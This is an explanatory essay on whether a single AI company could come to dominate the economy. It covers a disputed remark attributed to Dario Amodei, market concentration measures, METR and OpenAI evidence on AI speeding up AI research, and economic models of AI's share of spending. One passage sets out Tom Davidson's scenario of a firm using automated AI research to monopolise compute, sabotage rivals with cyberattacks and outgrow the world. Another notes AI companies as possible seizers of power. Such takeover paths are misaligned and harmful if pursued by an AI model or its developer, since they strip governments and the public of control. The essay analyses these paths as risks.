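# Whether commodity AI or government intervention would stop one AI company from dominating the economy

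## What would it mean for one AI provider to dominate the economy?

A single artificial intelligence (AI) company would dominate the economy if its AI became so much better than everyone else's that the company came to supply, own or control most of what the economy produces. A *provider* is a company that develops AI models and sells their use, directly or inside products. The candidates for dominance are the few providers that build *frontier models*, meaning models at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date. People who doubt this scenario usually argue either that AI will become a commodity with many sellers or that governments will step in.

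In August 2026, Gavin Baker, managing partner of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that he had heard from "multiple people I trust" about a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had supposedly said that "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point." *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Baker took the remark as evidence of a "maximalist" vision, and that David Sacks, a host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's AI czar, called it "hubristic". Baker said he would probably not bet on the forecast and joked that Anthropic was a long way from recovering rockets, according to *达里奥称Anthropic可能成为全球唯一公司，马斯克回应* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), a Chinese article that translates much of the exchange.

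Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's chief brand and communications officer, called the story "complete and utter nonsense." Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, wrote on X that it was false and that whoever had told it to Baker was lying. He said that economic concentration is among the things Anthropic worries about most, and that governments should not let any company have that much influence. He described AI as the most competitive market in the world, with all the largest companies intent on offering people smarter and cheaper models. He also acknowledged that capitalism would become very strange after artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area), and that companies would become something different.

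What Amodei said, if anything, remains unconfirmed. Baker named no witness, occasion or date. Amodei answered him on X on 15 August with two long posts about regulation and public trust, but neither confirmed nor denied the remark. Sacks wrote that Amodei "does not actually address" Baker's account, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. Kahn does report that Amodei sees a tendency to concentrate economic power as very different from a future with only one or a few companies, which amounts to rejecting the forecast. Baker did not fully retract the claim, although Xataka, a Spanish technology site, wrote that he had. He thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight" but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it. Denials from two named employees are stronger evidence than anonymous hearsay, though neither employee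 can know everything Amodei has said in private.

### Three meanings of dominance

Douglas described the market for AI in August 2026, while the remark Baker relayed was about every private company at some unstated later time, so the two were not quite arguing about the same thing. "Dominance" covers at least three claims, which need different evidence.

One claim is that a single firm will dominate the AI market. This is monopoly in the ordinary sense, and it depends on *market power*, the ability to keep prices above marginal cost without losing customers to rivals. *Marginal cost* is the cost of supplying one more unit, which for AI is mostly the computing needed to answer one more request. In July 2026, Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* quoted Baker on a world of two or three dominant laboratories with "90% inference margins". Inference means running a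 trained model to answer requests. At a 90 percent margin, a customer pays about ten times what the answer costs to compute, and only a seller facing little competition can charge that for long.

Prices and costs are hard to observe from outside, so competition authorities often start from market shares. The usual summary is the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all *n* firms in a market:

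HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly has an HHI of 100², or 10,000. US agencies call a market "highly concentrated" above 1,800. Take five firms with shares of 35, 30, 15, 10 and 10 percent:

35² + 30² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 1,225 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 100 = 2,550

A market of *n* equal firms has an HHI of 10,000/*n*. Dividing 10,000 by 2,550 gives 3.9, so this five-firm market is about as concentrated as a market of four equal firms. Squaring the shares gives the large firms most of the weight, and the two leaders account for 2,125 of the 2,550 points. The index depends on whether shares are measured by revenue, users or requests answered, which can differ widely for the same companies. It also does not measure market power directly. Two equal firms that sell identical products have an HHI of 5,000, yet they may undercut each other until price is close to marginal cost.

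A different claim is that the AI industry will outgrow or absorb other industries, however many firms it contains. National accounts and company revenues would show how much of total output comes from AI firms, and whether they now receive spending that used to go to software houses, law firms or banks. Share prices offer an early but weaker sign. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, recounts that a trillion-dollar selloff of software stocks followed Anthropic's February 2026 release of Claude Cowork with plug-ins for sales, finance and other fields. The selloff reflected investors' fears, but no industry had yet absorbed another. AI firms could also do more of the economy's work without earning a larger share of its revenue. geohot (2026), in *AI will be massively deflationary*, observes that if holes become ten times cheaper to dig, the market for digging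 them shrinks tenfold in dollars unless people want many more holes.

The strongest claim is that one firm will control most production and be able to defy governments. A large share of the AI market is weak evidence for this by itself. Models are one layer of the *AI stack*, the chain that runs from minerals, chips and data centres through models to applications, and a provider with the best model may still depend on other companies for chips and electricity. Testing the claim also requires knowing who owns the other layers, whether factories and public services could keep running without the provider, and whether the provider could get away with refusing a lawful order. One episode from 2026 offers evidence for and against the claim. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which showed that the US government could still give a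 leading provider orders. Kahn reports that the episode also helped prompt the British government to assess how losing access to such models would affect Britain's economy.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. One company could hold the whole AI market while AI remained a small part of spending, or AI could be an enormous industry with twenty rivals. The remark Baker relayed describes one firm that has absorbed every other private business, though in his telling governments would still exist beside it. Douglas's point about fierce competition applies only to the AI market as it stood when he wrote. He also complained that the same critics say Anthropic has no moat (investors' slang for an advantage that keeps competitors out) and then that it may end up as the only company left. Those two claims would contradict each other if they were about the same date, but someone could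 consistently think that Anthropic has little protection now and would have a great deal if it began to pull away from its rivals.

### Amodei's worry about concentration

Douglas posted a passage from Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* to show that Anthropic fears the concentration of economic power. Amodei treats this as a separate problem from unemployment and from inequality as such. He argues that democracy ultimately depends on the economy being unable to run without the population, which gives ordinary people leverage over those who govern. If AI does the work, people may lose that leverage, and a small group with enormous wealth could in effect control government policy.

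Amodei puts figures on this. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2 percent of US GDP in the Gilded Age. The same fraction today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. With powerful enough AI, he thinks, AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps application companies could take in about $3 trillion a year and be worth about $30 trillion. A footnote works the revenue out for a single firm. Labour across the economy is worth $60 trillion a year. A company that supplied the same labour at 20 percent of the human cost, and held a quarter of the market, would earn

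$60 trillion × 0.20 × 0.25 = $3 trillion

even if cheaper labour created no extra demand. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, by the figure Kahn gives, so the company would have to grow about 46-fold to get there. And $3 trillion is still nowhere near most of an economy. Amodei's Rockefeller comparison implies a US GDP of about $30 trillion, so the $60 trillion can only be a figure for the world, and the hypothetical company would collect 5 percent of it. His fear therefore sets in long before any firm controls most production. It needs only fortunes large enough to bend a government.

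Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among those who might use powerful AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and other non-democratic countries with large data centres. The companies have the data centres, the frontier models and the expertise, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. He writes that they mainly lack "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state", so much of what a takeover would require would be illegal for them or would at least arouse suspicion. These obstacles are a reason to think that dominance in the strongest sense would be harder to achieve than a monopoly over AI models.

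Amodei also describes how a leader could become hard to catch. Each generation of AI can help design and train the next, a loop that researchers call *recursive self-improvement*, and whoever is ahead when the loop takes hold may move further ahead. He raises this about authoritarian countries, but the same mechanism could apply to companies. The *capability gap* is the difference in what two providers' AI systems can do at the same date. The *lead* is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. If progress speeds up, a follower can stay six months behind while the capability gap grows, because more progress happens in six months than before.

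In his August reply to Baker, Amodei wrote that AI "structurally" tends to concentrate power. He attributed this to the scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them with more computing power and data. On this view, whoever can afford the most computing power has the advantage, whether or not regulators help them.

A company can believe all this and still add to the concentration. The main reason appears in Amodei's essay, which argues that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". A company that accepts this premise, and trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals, has a motive to stay in front, which means buying computing power on a scale that favours a few large firms. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 post by thezvi, reproduces a list of such behaviour compiled by a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin cites Anthropic's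 in-house chip team, its deals for $500 billion of computing, its heavy internal spending on faster AI research, the 26 percent of AI development tasks that Claude now "leads", and the comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of costly choices that point the other way, including Anthropic's support for export controls on chips and for California's AI law SB 53, and the delay of its Mythos model.

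An AI company can argue that its restraint would achieve little because competitors would build the same thing nearly as fast. This holds only while competitors are close behind, and then no company is near dominance. If one company's lead grew, its competitors would take longer to build the same thing, and the leader could no longer use this argument when its progress mattered most for concentration.

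### The two replies

*Commodification* happens when rival products become interchangeable, so buyers choose by price. Those who expect this in AI argue that competitors can soon reproduce any advance, that customers then move to the cheapest model that is good enough, and that prices fall towards marginal cost, so the leader cannot turn better technology into market power. Marcus's *China catches up* similarly argues that the lack of a moat leads to more competitors, then price wars, then scarce profits. Two practices make catching up cheaper. One is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The other is releasing *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The Business Times' *The AI price war has begun* notes that licence terms may still apply and that the developer need not release the training code or detailed information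 about the data. Those who expect commodification could cite the summer of 2026. Big Technology reported that Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese developer Moonshot all released new models within eight days in July, and that SpaceX priced its own at less than half of what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.8. In August, AFP's *Chinese AI drives price competition among US labs* (2026) described the pressure on American laboratories to lower their prices.

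The other reply is that a government would intervene, because even a very rich company operates under laws it did not write and on territory it does not control. A state can block a company's mergers or break it up under competition law, regulate its prices or its models, tax its profits, take a share in its ownership, or nationalise it. Douglas relied partly on this reply when he wrote that governments should not allow any company so much influence. Amodei's essay also favours progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular. Public ownership was under discussion by June, when Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump expected to meet AI companies about a federal "partnership", which might pass company dividends on to Americans, while Sacks warned against direct government ownership and control. Sacks also holds that regulation entrenches the leading companies, which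 Amodei disputes. Baker told Douglas that a few months earlier he had seen nationalisation as the main risk for Anthropic.

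## How could a lead in AI turn into control of most production?

The forecast that Baker relayed came with no explanation of how a single company could get so far. Tom Davidson had sketched an explanation a year earlier, in an appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Most of the essay is about whether the country leading in AI could produce nearly all of the world's output just by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative. The appendix applies the argument to a company.

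The company automates its own AI research before anyone else does, and its models improve in a burst that rivals cannot match, giving it a temporary monopoly on frontier AI. To prolong the monopoly, it buys up the great majority of the world's AI computing power. It can outbid its rivals because its demonstrations attract more investment, or because its algorithms get more useful work out of each chip, which makes chips worth more to it than to anyone else. Davidson adds that the company could lobby for favourable regulation and sabotage competitors with cyberattacks. The company then uses its AI to build factories, robots and other physical capital until it owns more than everyone else combined.

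Each step depends on the one before it. The early steps also depend on how fast AI improves, and the last step depends on how fast machines can make more machines.

### From a fixed lead to a growing gap

Suppose that capability doubles every *d* months and that a follower is *L* months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

capability gap = 2^(L/d)

If AI capability doubles every four months, a company with a four-month lead has AI twice as capable as its nearest rival's. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the company's AI 16 times as capable.

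The formula needs a scale that defines "twice as capable". One candidate is the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, popularised this measure, and its original chart showed the length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a provider with a four-month lead has a model that can handle tasks twice as long as its follower's model can. Each halving of the doubling time squares that ratio, so the same four-month lead would mean tasks four times as long if progress were twice as fast, and 16 times as long if it were four times as fast.

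All this assumes that the follower makes the same progress as the leader at the same speed, only later. If AI speeds up research only at the leading company, the lead grows. Suppose both companies start at the same speed and the leader then doubles its speed for a year. It makes two years' worth of progress in that time, so the follower falls another 12 months behind. But the follower can shorten the lead by copying the leader.

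A wide gap on this scale also doesn't necessarily mean a wide gap in sales. A customer with an hour-long task gains little from a model that can work for a week if a cheaper model already does the task well. The gap matters most for work that only the leader's model can do, and AI research may be the most important work of that kind.

### Growth that feeds on itself

Countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years in recent history. Under this exponential growth, if American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same rate, it stays eight times as large. Davidson expects the growth pattern to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country can turn its output into more machines, but it cannot quickly turn it into more workers. With such AI, it could use its output to build chips and robots that do people's work, then use what they produce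 to build still more of them. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got larger, which economists call superexponential growth. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

His charts use the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate at any moment is k times its output, so that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take k = 0.01 and two economies with starting outputs of 2 and 1. At first they grow at 2 and 1 percent a year. After 25 years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the larger has gone from twice to three times the size of the smaller. After 40 years they are 10 and 1.67. After 49 years they are 100 and 1.96, and the larger economy produces 98 percent of the total. In year 50 the equation gives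 it infinite output, so the curve can only describe a stretch of history before growth runs into physical limits. Davidson thinks that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to become the vast majority of the world economy. He finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, infrastructure could double in weeks.

Countries that trade freely grow as one economy, so whether a country can outgrow the rest of the world depends on the size of its trading bloc. The US produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson considers this within reach for the US, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise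 in the ratio of American to foreign output, from 1:3 to 8:3, would take the American share to about 70 percent. The US and its allies together already produce more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. Without trade, the US would have to work out for itself how to build the chip-printing machines that the Dutch company ASML makes. Davidson thinks the leader could still outgrow the rest of the world. If a sudden break in trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of the total and could then grow faster than the others. If its economy doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten to cut off trade to negotiate terms that preserve its advantage.

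The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that technology would spread from the leading country to others. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the US for decades. AI spreads this way too. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a chart of performance against computing time was enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. Other developers can distil any model that a company sells access to, and engineers can reverse-engineer a robot or a chip. Ordinary business would also spread the technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI would earn the most by directing production in places like Germany. The robots made there would then build the next generation in Germany too. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with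 a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

### Why copying threatens a company less

The effort has to be so large because a country contains many companies. An American firm that sells advanced robots abroad keeps the profit, but the whole country shares the loss of national advantage. If that firm holds back, an American competitor may make the sale instead. To stop these sales, the government would have to forbid them even though its own companies want to make them and they would raise national income.

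A company with a monopoly earns the profit from each sale and also bears the damage if the sale helps someone else catch up, so it can weigh one against the other. It can sell a weaker model and keep its best one for itself, or instruct its AI not to help customers copy its technology. Davidson therefore expects the spread of technology to be less of a problem for a company than for a country.

Copying would still trouble the company somewhat. Until the company owns factories and mines, it needs money, materials and other people's machines, and it gets them by selling something that outsiders can study. A supplier with a monopoly of its own might demand a large share of the profits, or wait and deal with the follower. Copying matters more when it is fast. Engineers without AI who take months to understand a product will always be behind if the company replaces it every few weeks, but engineers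 with only slightly worse AI than the company's could keep up much better. Secrecy therefore works best when the company's AI is already far ahead.

A company starts in a much weaker position than a country because no firm produces anything close to half of world output. In Davidson's scenario, a company with a monopoly on frontier AI would control close to 100 percent of the world's cognitive labour, weighted by quality. But production also needs machines, buildings and manual labour, which other people control. To control most production, the company would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor also automates AI research and ends the monopoly.

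### The race to own half the world's capital

Buying that much is out of the question. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so even $1 trillion a year, more than the US government spends on physical capital, would barely change who owns it. The company would need capital that reproduces itself, such as robots that build robot factories. Davidson supposes, generously by his own account, that it has acquired $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months left before it loses its edge. At one doubling a month it succeeds:

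$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

Growing from $1 trillion to $400 trillion requires about 8.6 doublings (log₂ 400). That would take a little under nine months at one doubling a month, or nearly nine years at one a year. Even if the company started with $10 trillion, it would need 5.3 doublings.

The calculation leaves the rest of the world standing still. If the company's capital doubles every *d* years and everyone else's every *D* years, the company draws level after

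t = 8.6 / (1/d − 1/D) years

| Company's capital doubles every | Rest of the world does not grow | Rest of the world doubles every 30 years | Rest of the world doubles every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | 8.6 months | 8.7 months | 9.0 months |
| 3 months | 2.2 years | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |
| year | 8.6 years | 8.9 years | 17.3 years |
| 2 years | 17.3 years | 18.5 years | never |

If the rest of the world's production keeps doubling every 30 years, that growth would hardly delay a company whose production doubles every year. If others also had self-reproducing machines, even fairly slow ones, the company would need twice as long to control most production. The spread of AI would then matter again, because the company's own customers would be using its AI to expand their factories. But if the company's production doubled every month, almost nothing others did would make much difference,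 and the outcome would depend on whether machines can multiply that quickly.

Davidson thinks it is plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the world, since it would need a strong monopoly, very fast self-reproducing machines and no government intervention. He estimates that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI arrives. At that rate, the company would have to hold its monopoly for about nine years.

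Davidson now thinks the calculation should start not from AGI but from the AI that exists just after a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating rate. That AI would be far better than human engineers and might design machines that multiply much faster than once a year. He therefore finds the company's success more plausible than he did at first, though he gives no number. The correction also makes the argument depend more on its first step, because if AI research does not strongly accelerate itself, the company gets neither the monopoly nor the exceptional AI engineers.

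Even a company that won this race might not stay ahead, because growth eventually reaches the limits of technology and followers can then catch up. Davidson argues that whoever was temporarily ahead could make that lead permanent by expanding into space and claiming the sun's energy there, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. He makes this argument about countries and leaves open whether the first to arrive could take more than its share.

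### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Only the first step of Davidson's argument can be tested against data so far. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that "we are not there yet" on recursive self-improvement without any human help. The company also reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025.

Eight times the code does not make eight times the research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. A July note from METR (2026) estimates the difference with a standard economic model, in which a researcher who used to spend a fraction β of working time on code, and now produces M times as much, becomes M^β times as productive. With half the time spent on code, this gives

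8^0.5 = 2.83

The estimate assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and it counts only help with code. More direct measurements are scarce. In another July note, METR (2026) points out that most benchmarks of AI research have no human score for comparison, or only one for 8 or 40 hours of work, and that their problems often resemble textbook exercises more than frontier research.

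OpenAI has published more about its own research than the other companies. In September, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its research organisation was running agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, found that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent, though researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over as the models improved. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

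More activity does not necessarily mean faster progress, as TechRadar notes in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The best evidence on progress comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. But AI could not yet make highly significant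 contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* (2026).

The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The choice of models affects any such test. In its own work on whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI prepares its data in four ways, for instance by counting only models that set a record or only the main releases of three large companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before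 October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. This matters for dominance because acceleration opens a capability gap only when the company is already in front. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in inputs such as spending but do not settle how much AI itself contributed.

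Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that if METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast as before, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. Capability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of algorithms, and faster research speeds up only the algorithmic gains. To double the overall pace, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas become harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but METR regarded this as very weak evidence.

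Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that the process could compound until it produces superintelligence within a year. The same arithmetic gives a reason to doubt this, because ten times the labour raises the rate of discovery only about three times (the square root of ten is 3.2). The shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain. On these assumptions, a rival with slower researchers but ten times as much computing power for experiments would keep up, which is why buying computing power is so important in Davidson's story. OpenAI's researchers seem to value it too. In the November survey, they would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep their agents for three months, but only 30 percent of its computing power.

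Data from the other companies show less acceleration. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using its own version of the Epoch index, has measured frontier progress of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17 percent higher, even though its use of agents per researcher had grown elevenfold. The staff who worked on OpenAI's latest models attributed most of the key ideas to people, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

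Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time. By the lead-to-gap formula, a four-month lead then produces a 1.9-fold gap in task length at 14 points a year and a 2.1-fold gap at 16.4 points. Even at double the 14-point pace, the gap would be 3.6-fold, well short of 16-fold.

Naam doubts that the index describes real work. From figures that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released on their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. His result is compatible with OpenAI's 46 percent success on tasks of two to four hours, because a model can complete nearly half of long tasks and still fall short of 80 percent on much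 shorter ones. The result is evidence against any forecast in which AI soon does research unsupervised, but it weakens Cotra's argument less, because that argument requires only that AI help researchers get much more done.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's earlier tests to work that calls for judgement. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks, but when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Developers can train models on code and mathematics by checking the answers automatically. They cannot easily check the choice of a research direction this way, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. If this weakness lasts, people will remain the bottleneck in AI research, and the leading company's period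 of rapid progress will be shorter than Davidson's scenario requires.

So far, AI has probably about doubled the pace of measurable progress at one company, and other companies also use AI in their research. This would widen the capability gap between a leader and its followers without giving any company a monopoly. There is no comparable evidence yet about the last step, in which machines multiply every month.

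Anthropic already keeps some of its knowledge about AI development secret. METR's assessment drew on three models that Anthropic had not released, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing what drives the acceleration in its AI development "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive. Anthropic's motive may be safety, profit or both, but it was able to withhold knowledge that would have helped its rivals without a government coordinating this.

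## Would cheap AI make the AI industry a larger or a smaller part of the economy?

An AI company could keep its lead for years even if the AI industry is a small part of the economy. Agriculture, for example, feeds everyone, but its share of GDP is falling towards zero. To dominate other industries, AI firms would need to take in a growing share of all spending. Better technology can raise or lower that share, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper but pay less for each unit.

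In 1967 the economist William Baumol described what happens when the lower price matters more. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, but barbers' wages must keep up with wages in industries where productivity has soared, so haircuts become expensive compared with factory goods. Sectors where productivity grows slowly then take a rising share of GDP from those where it grows quickly, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the idea to AI and argues that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". geohot's point that cheaper holes shrink the market for digging them is a version of the same argument.

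### The arithmetic of a price fall

How far the share moves depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. If AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to everything else, buyers use about σ percent more of it relative to everything else. Spending on AI, divided by spending on everything else, therefore changes in proportion to

(relative price of AI)^(1 − σ)

Suppose AI accounts for 20 percent of spending, and its price then falls a hundredfold relative to other prices.

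With σ = 0.5: 0.25 × 0.01^0.5 = 0.025, a share of 0.025/1.025 = 2.4 percent

With σ = 1.5: 0.25 × 0.01^(−0.5) = 2.5, a share of 2.5/3.5 = 71 percent

In the low case people use ten times as much AI relative to everything else, which does not make up for a price a hundred times lower. In the high case they use a thousand times as much.

| σ | AI's share after a 100-fold price fall | After a 1,000-fold price fall |
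|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 89% |
| 2 | 96% | 99.6% |

The starting share of 20 percent is hypothetical. Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year equals about 0.2 percent of US GDP.

The table also assumes that AI keeps doing the same kinds of work, only more cheaply. Aghion and colleagues allow for AI taking over new work. They divide production into many tasks. Machines do a fraction β of them, using an amount K of capital, and people do the rest with an amount L of labour. The machines' share of GDP, divided by the people's share, is then

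(β / (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (L / K)^((1 − σ)/σ)

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, machines do half the tasks, and capital (K) equals labor (L), then machines and workers each receive half of GDP. If capital then grows tenfold, the machines' share drops to 9 percent. But if machines also spread to 90 percent of the tasks, their share rises to 89 percent.

Aghion and colleagues describe a race between automation and falling prices, and say that economists do not know enough to predict which will have the larger effect. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Eventually they do nearly everything, but their output is so cheap that it levels off at about a third of GDP, and workers still earn the other two-thirds. If machines take over tasks fast enough, though, their share of GDP can approach 100 percent.

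### What economists know about σ

Most evidence from past automation puts σ below 1. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses 0.3 in its model of the US economy. It cites a meta-analysis that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and recent studies with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. It treats these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because they also include the substitution that occurs when firms respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks.

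Computers are the closest precedent. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, computers' share of the income paid to labour and capital rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calculates that infinite software would make Americans only about 2 percent richer, because software is 2 percent of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, making an input infinitely abundant multiplies output by 1/(1 − s), where s is the input's initial share of spending. Output would therefore rise by about 2 percent for software and by 25 percent for an input that starts at 20 percent of spending.

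These figures describe machines that did a fairly narrow range of tasks. AI that could do most office work would start from a much larger s. Economists also disagree about whether σ as measured today is a good guide to such a change. Barnett argued in 2025 that AI could raise output enormously because remote work substitutes very easily for other work. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* replies that today's elasticity for the whole economy cannot show whether a bottleneck exists, because an average can hide one task that nothing can replace, and that task may start to matter only when everything else is plentiful.

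In AI research, estimates of σ depend heavily on which inputs are measured. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ between researchers and computing power at 2.58, which would mean that computing power can easily replace researchers. When the paper counts experiments at the scale of frontier models instead of raw computing power, its estimate is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that computing power can hardly replace researchers at all.

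Data on what people pay for AI suggest that σ is near 1 for now. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that a 1 percent price cut raises use of language models by slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. As long as AI is a small part of spending, this elasticity is close to σ. With an elasticity of 1.1, a hundredfold price cut would raise spending on AI by only about 58 percent. But firms need time to reorganise their work around cheaper AI, so the long-run elasticity may be higher. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, finds that demand responds little to price overall, although total use rose sharply for some models that became very cheap.

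### If machines could do physical work too

Full automation would stop labour from being a bottleneck, which is what protects workers' share of income. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, once machines do every task, output grows in proportion to capital and all income goes to the owners of capital, however low the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is.

This could take a long time. Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes only when machines take over the last tasks that depend on people. If automation follows its historical pattern, growth reaches just 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, income in their equations becomes infinite around 2060. Both simulations extrapolate from past automation, so they would underestimate how fast growth rises if AI research sped up as sharply as Davidson supposes.

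Capital would include much more than AI. A robot run by software still needs metal, electricity and somewhere to work. If AI models became abundant and these things did not, Baumol's argument would apply again, and spending would shift from the owners of models to the owners of mines, power stations and land. An AI company would profit from full automation mainly if it owned such assets, which is why the company in Davidson's scenario has to build factories and robots as well as models.

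### The price has to fall

In the bottleneck argument, AI's share of spending shrinks because buyers pay less for AI. Aghion and colleagues assume a competitive market, and Jones and Tonetti assume perfect competition. Any fall in cost therefore lowers the price in both models, whereas a monopolist could keep the price up and take the savings as profit.

Suppose one company supplies all AI, initially at cost, and takes 20 percent of spending. Its costs fall a hundredfold but it leaves the price alone. Customers go on spending 20 percent, and 99 percent of that is now profit, equal to 19.8 percent of all spending. It could do even better by charging more. With σ = 0.5, doubling the price would raise its share to

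0.25 × 2^0.5 = 0.354, and 0.354/1.354 = 26 percent

A low σ therefore makes an AI monopoly more lucrative, even though it makes a competitive AI industry shrink. If σ were 1.5, the monopolist would have some reason to cut its price as its costs fell, because lower prices would bring in more revenue. But it would still charge about three times its cost while AI was a small part of spending.

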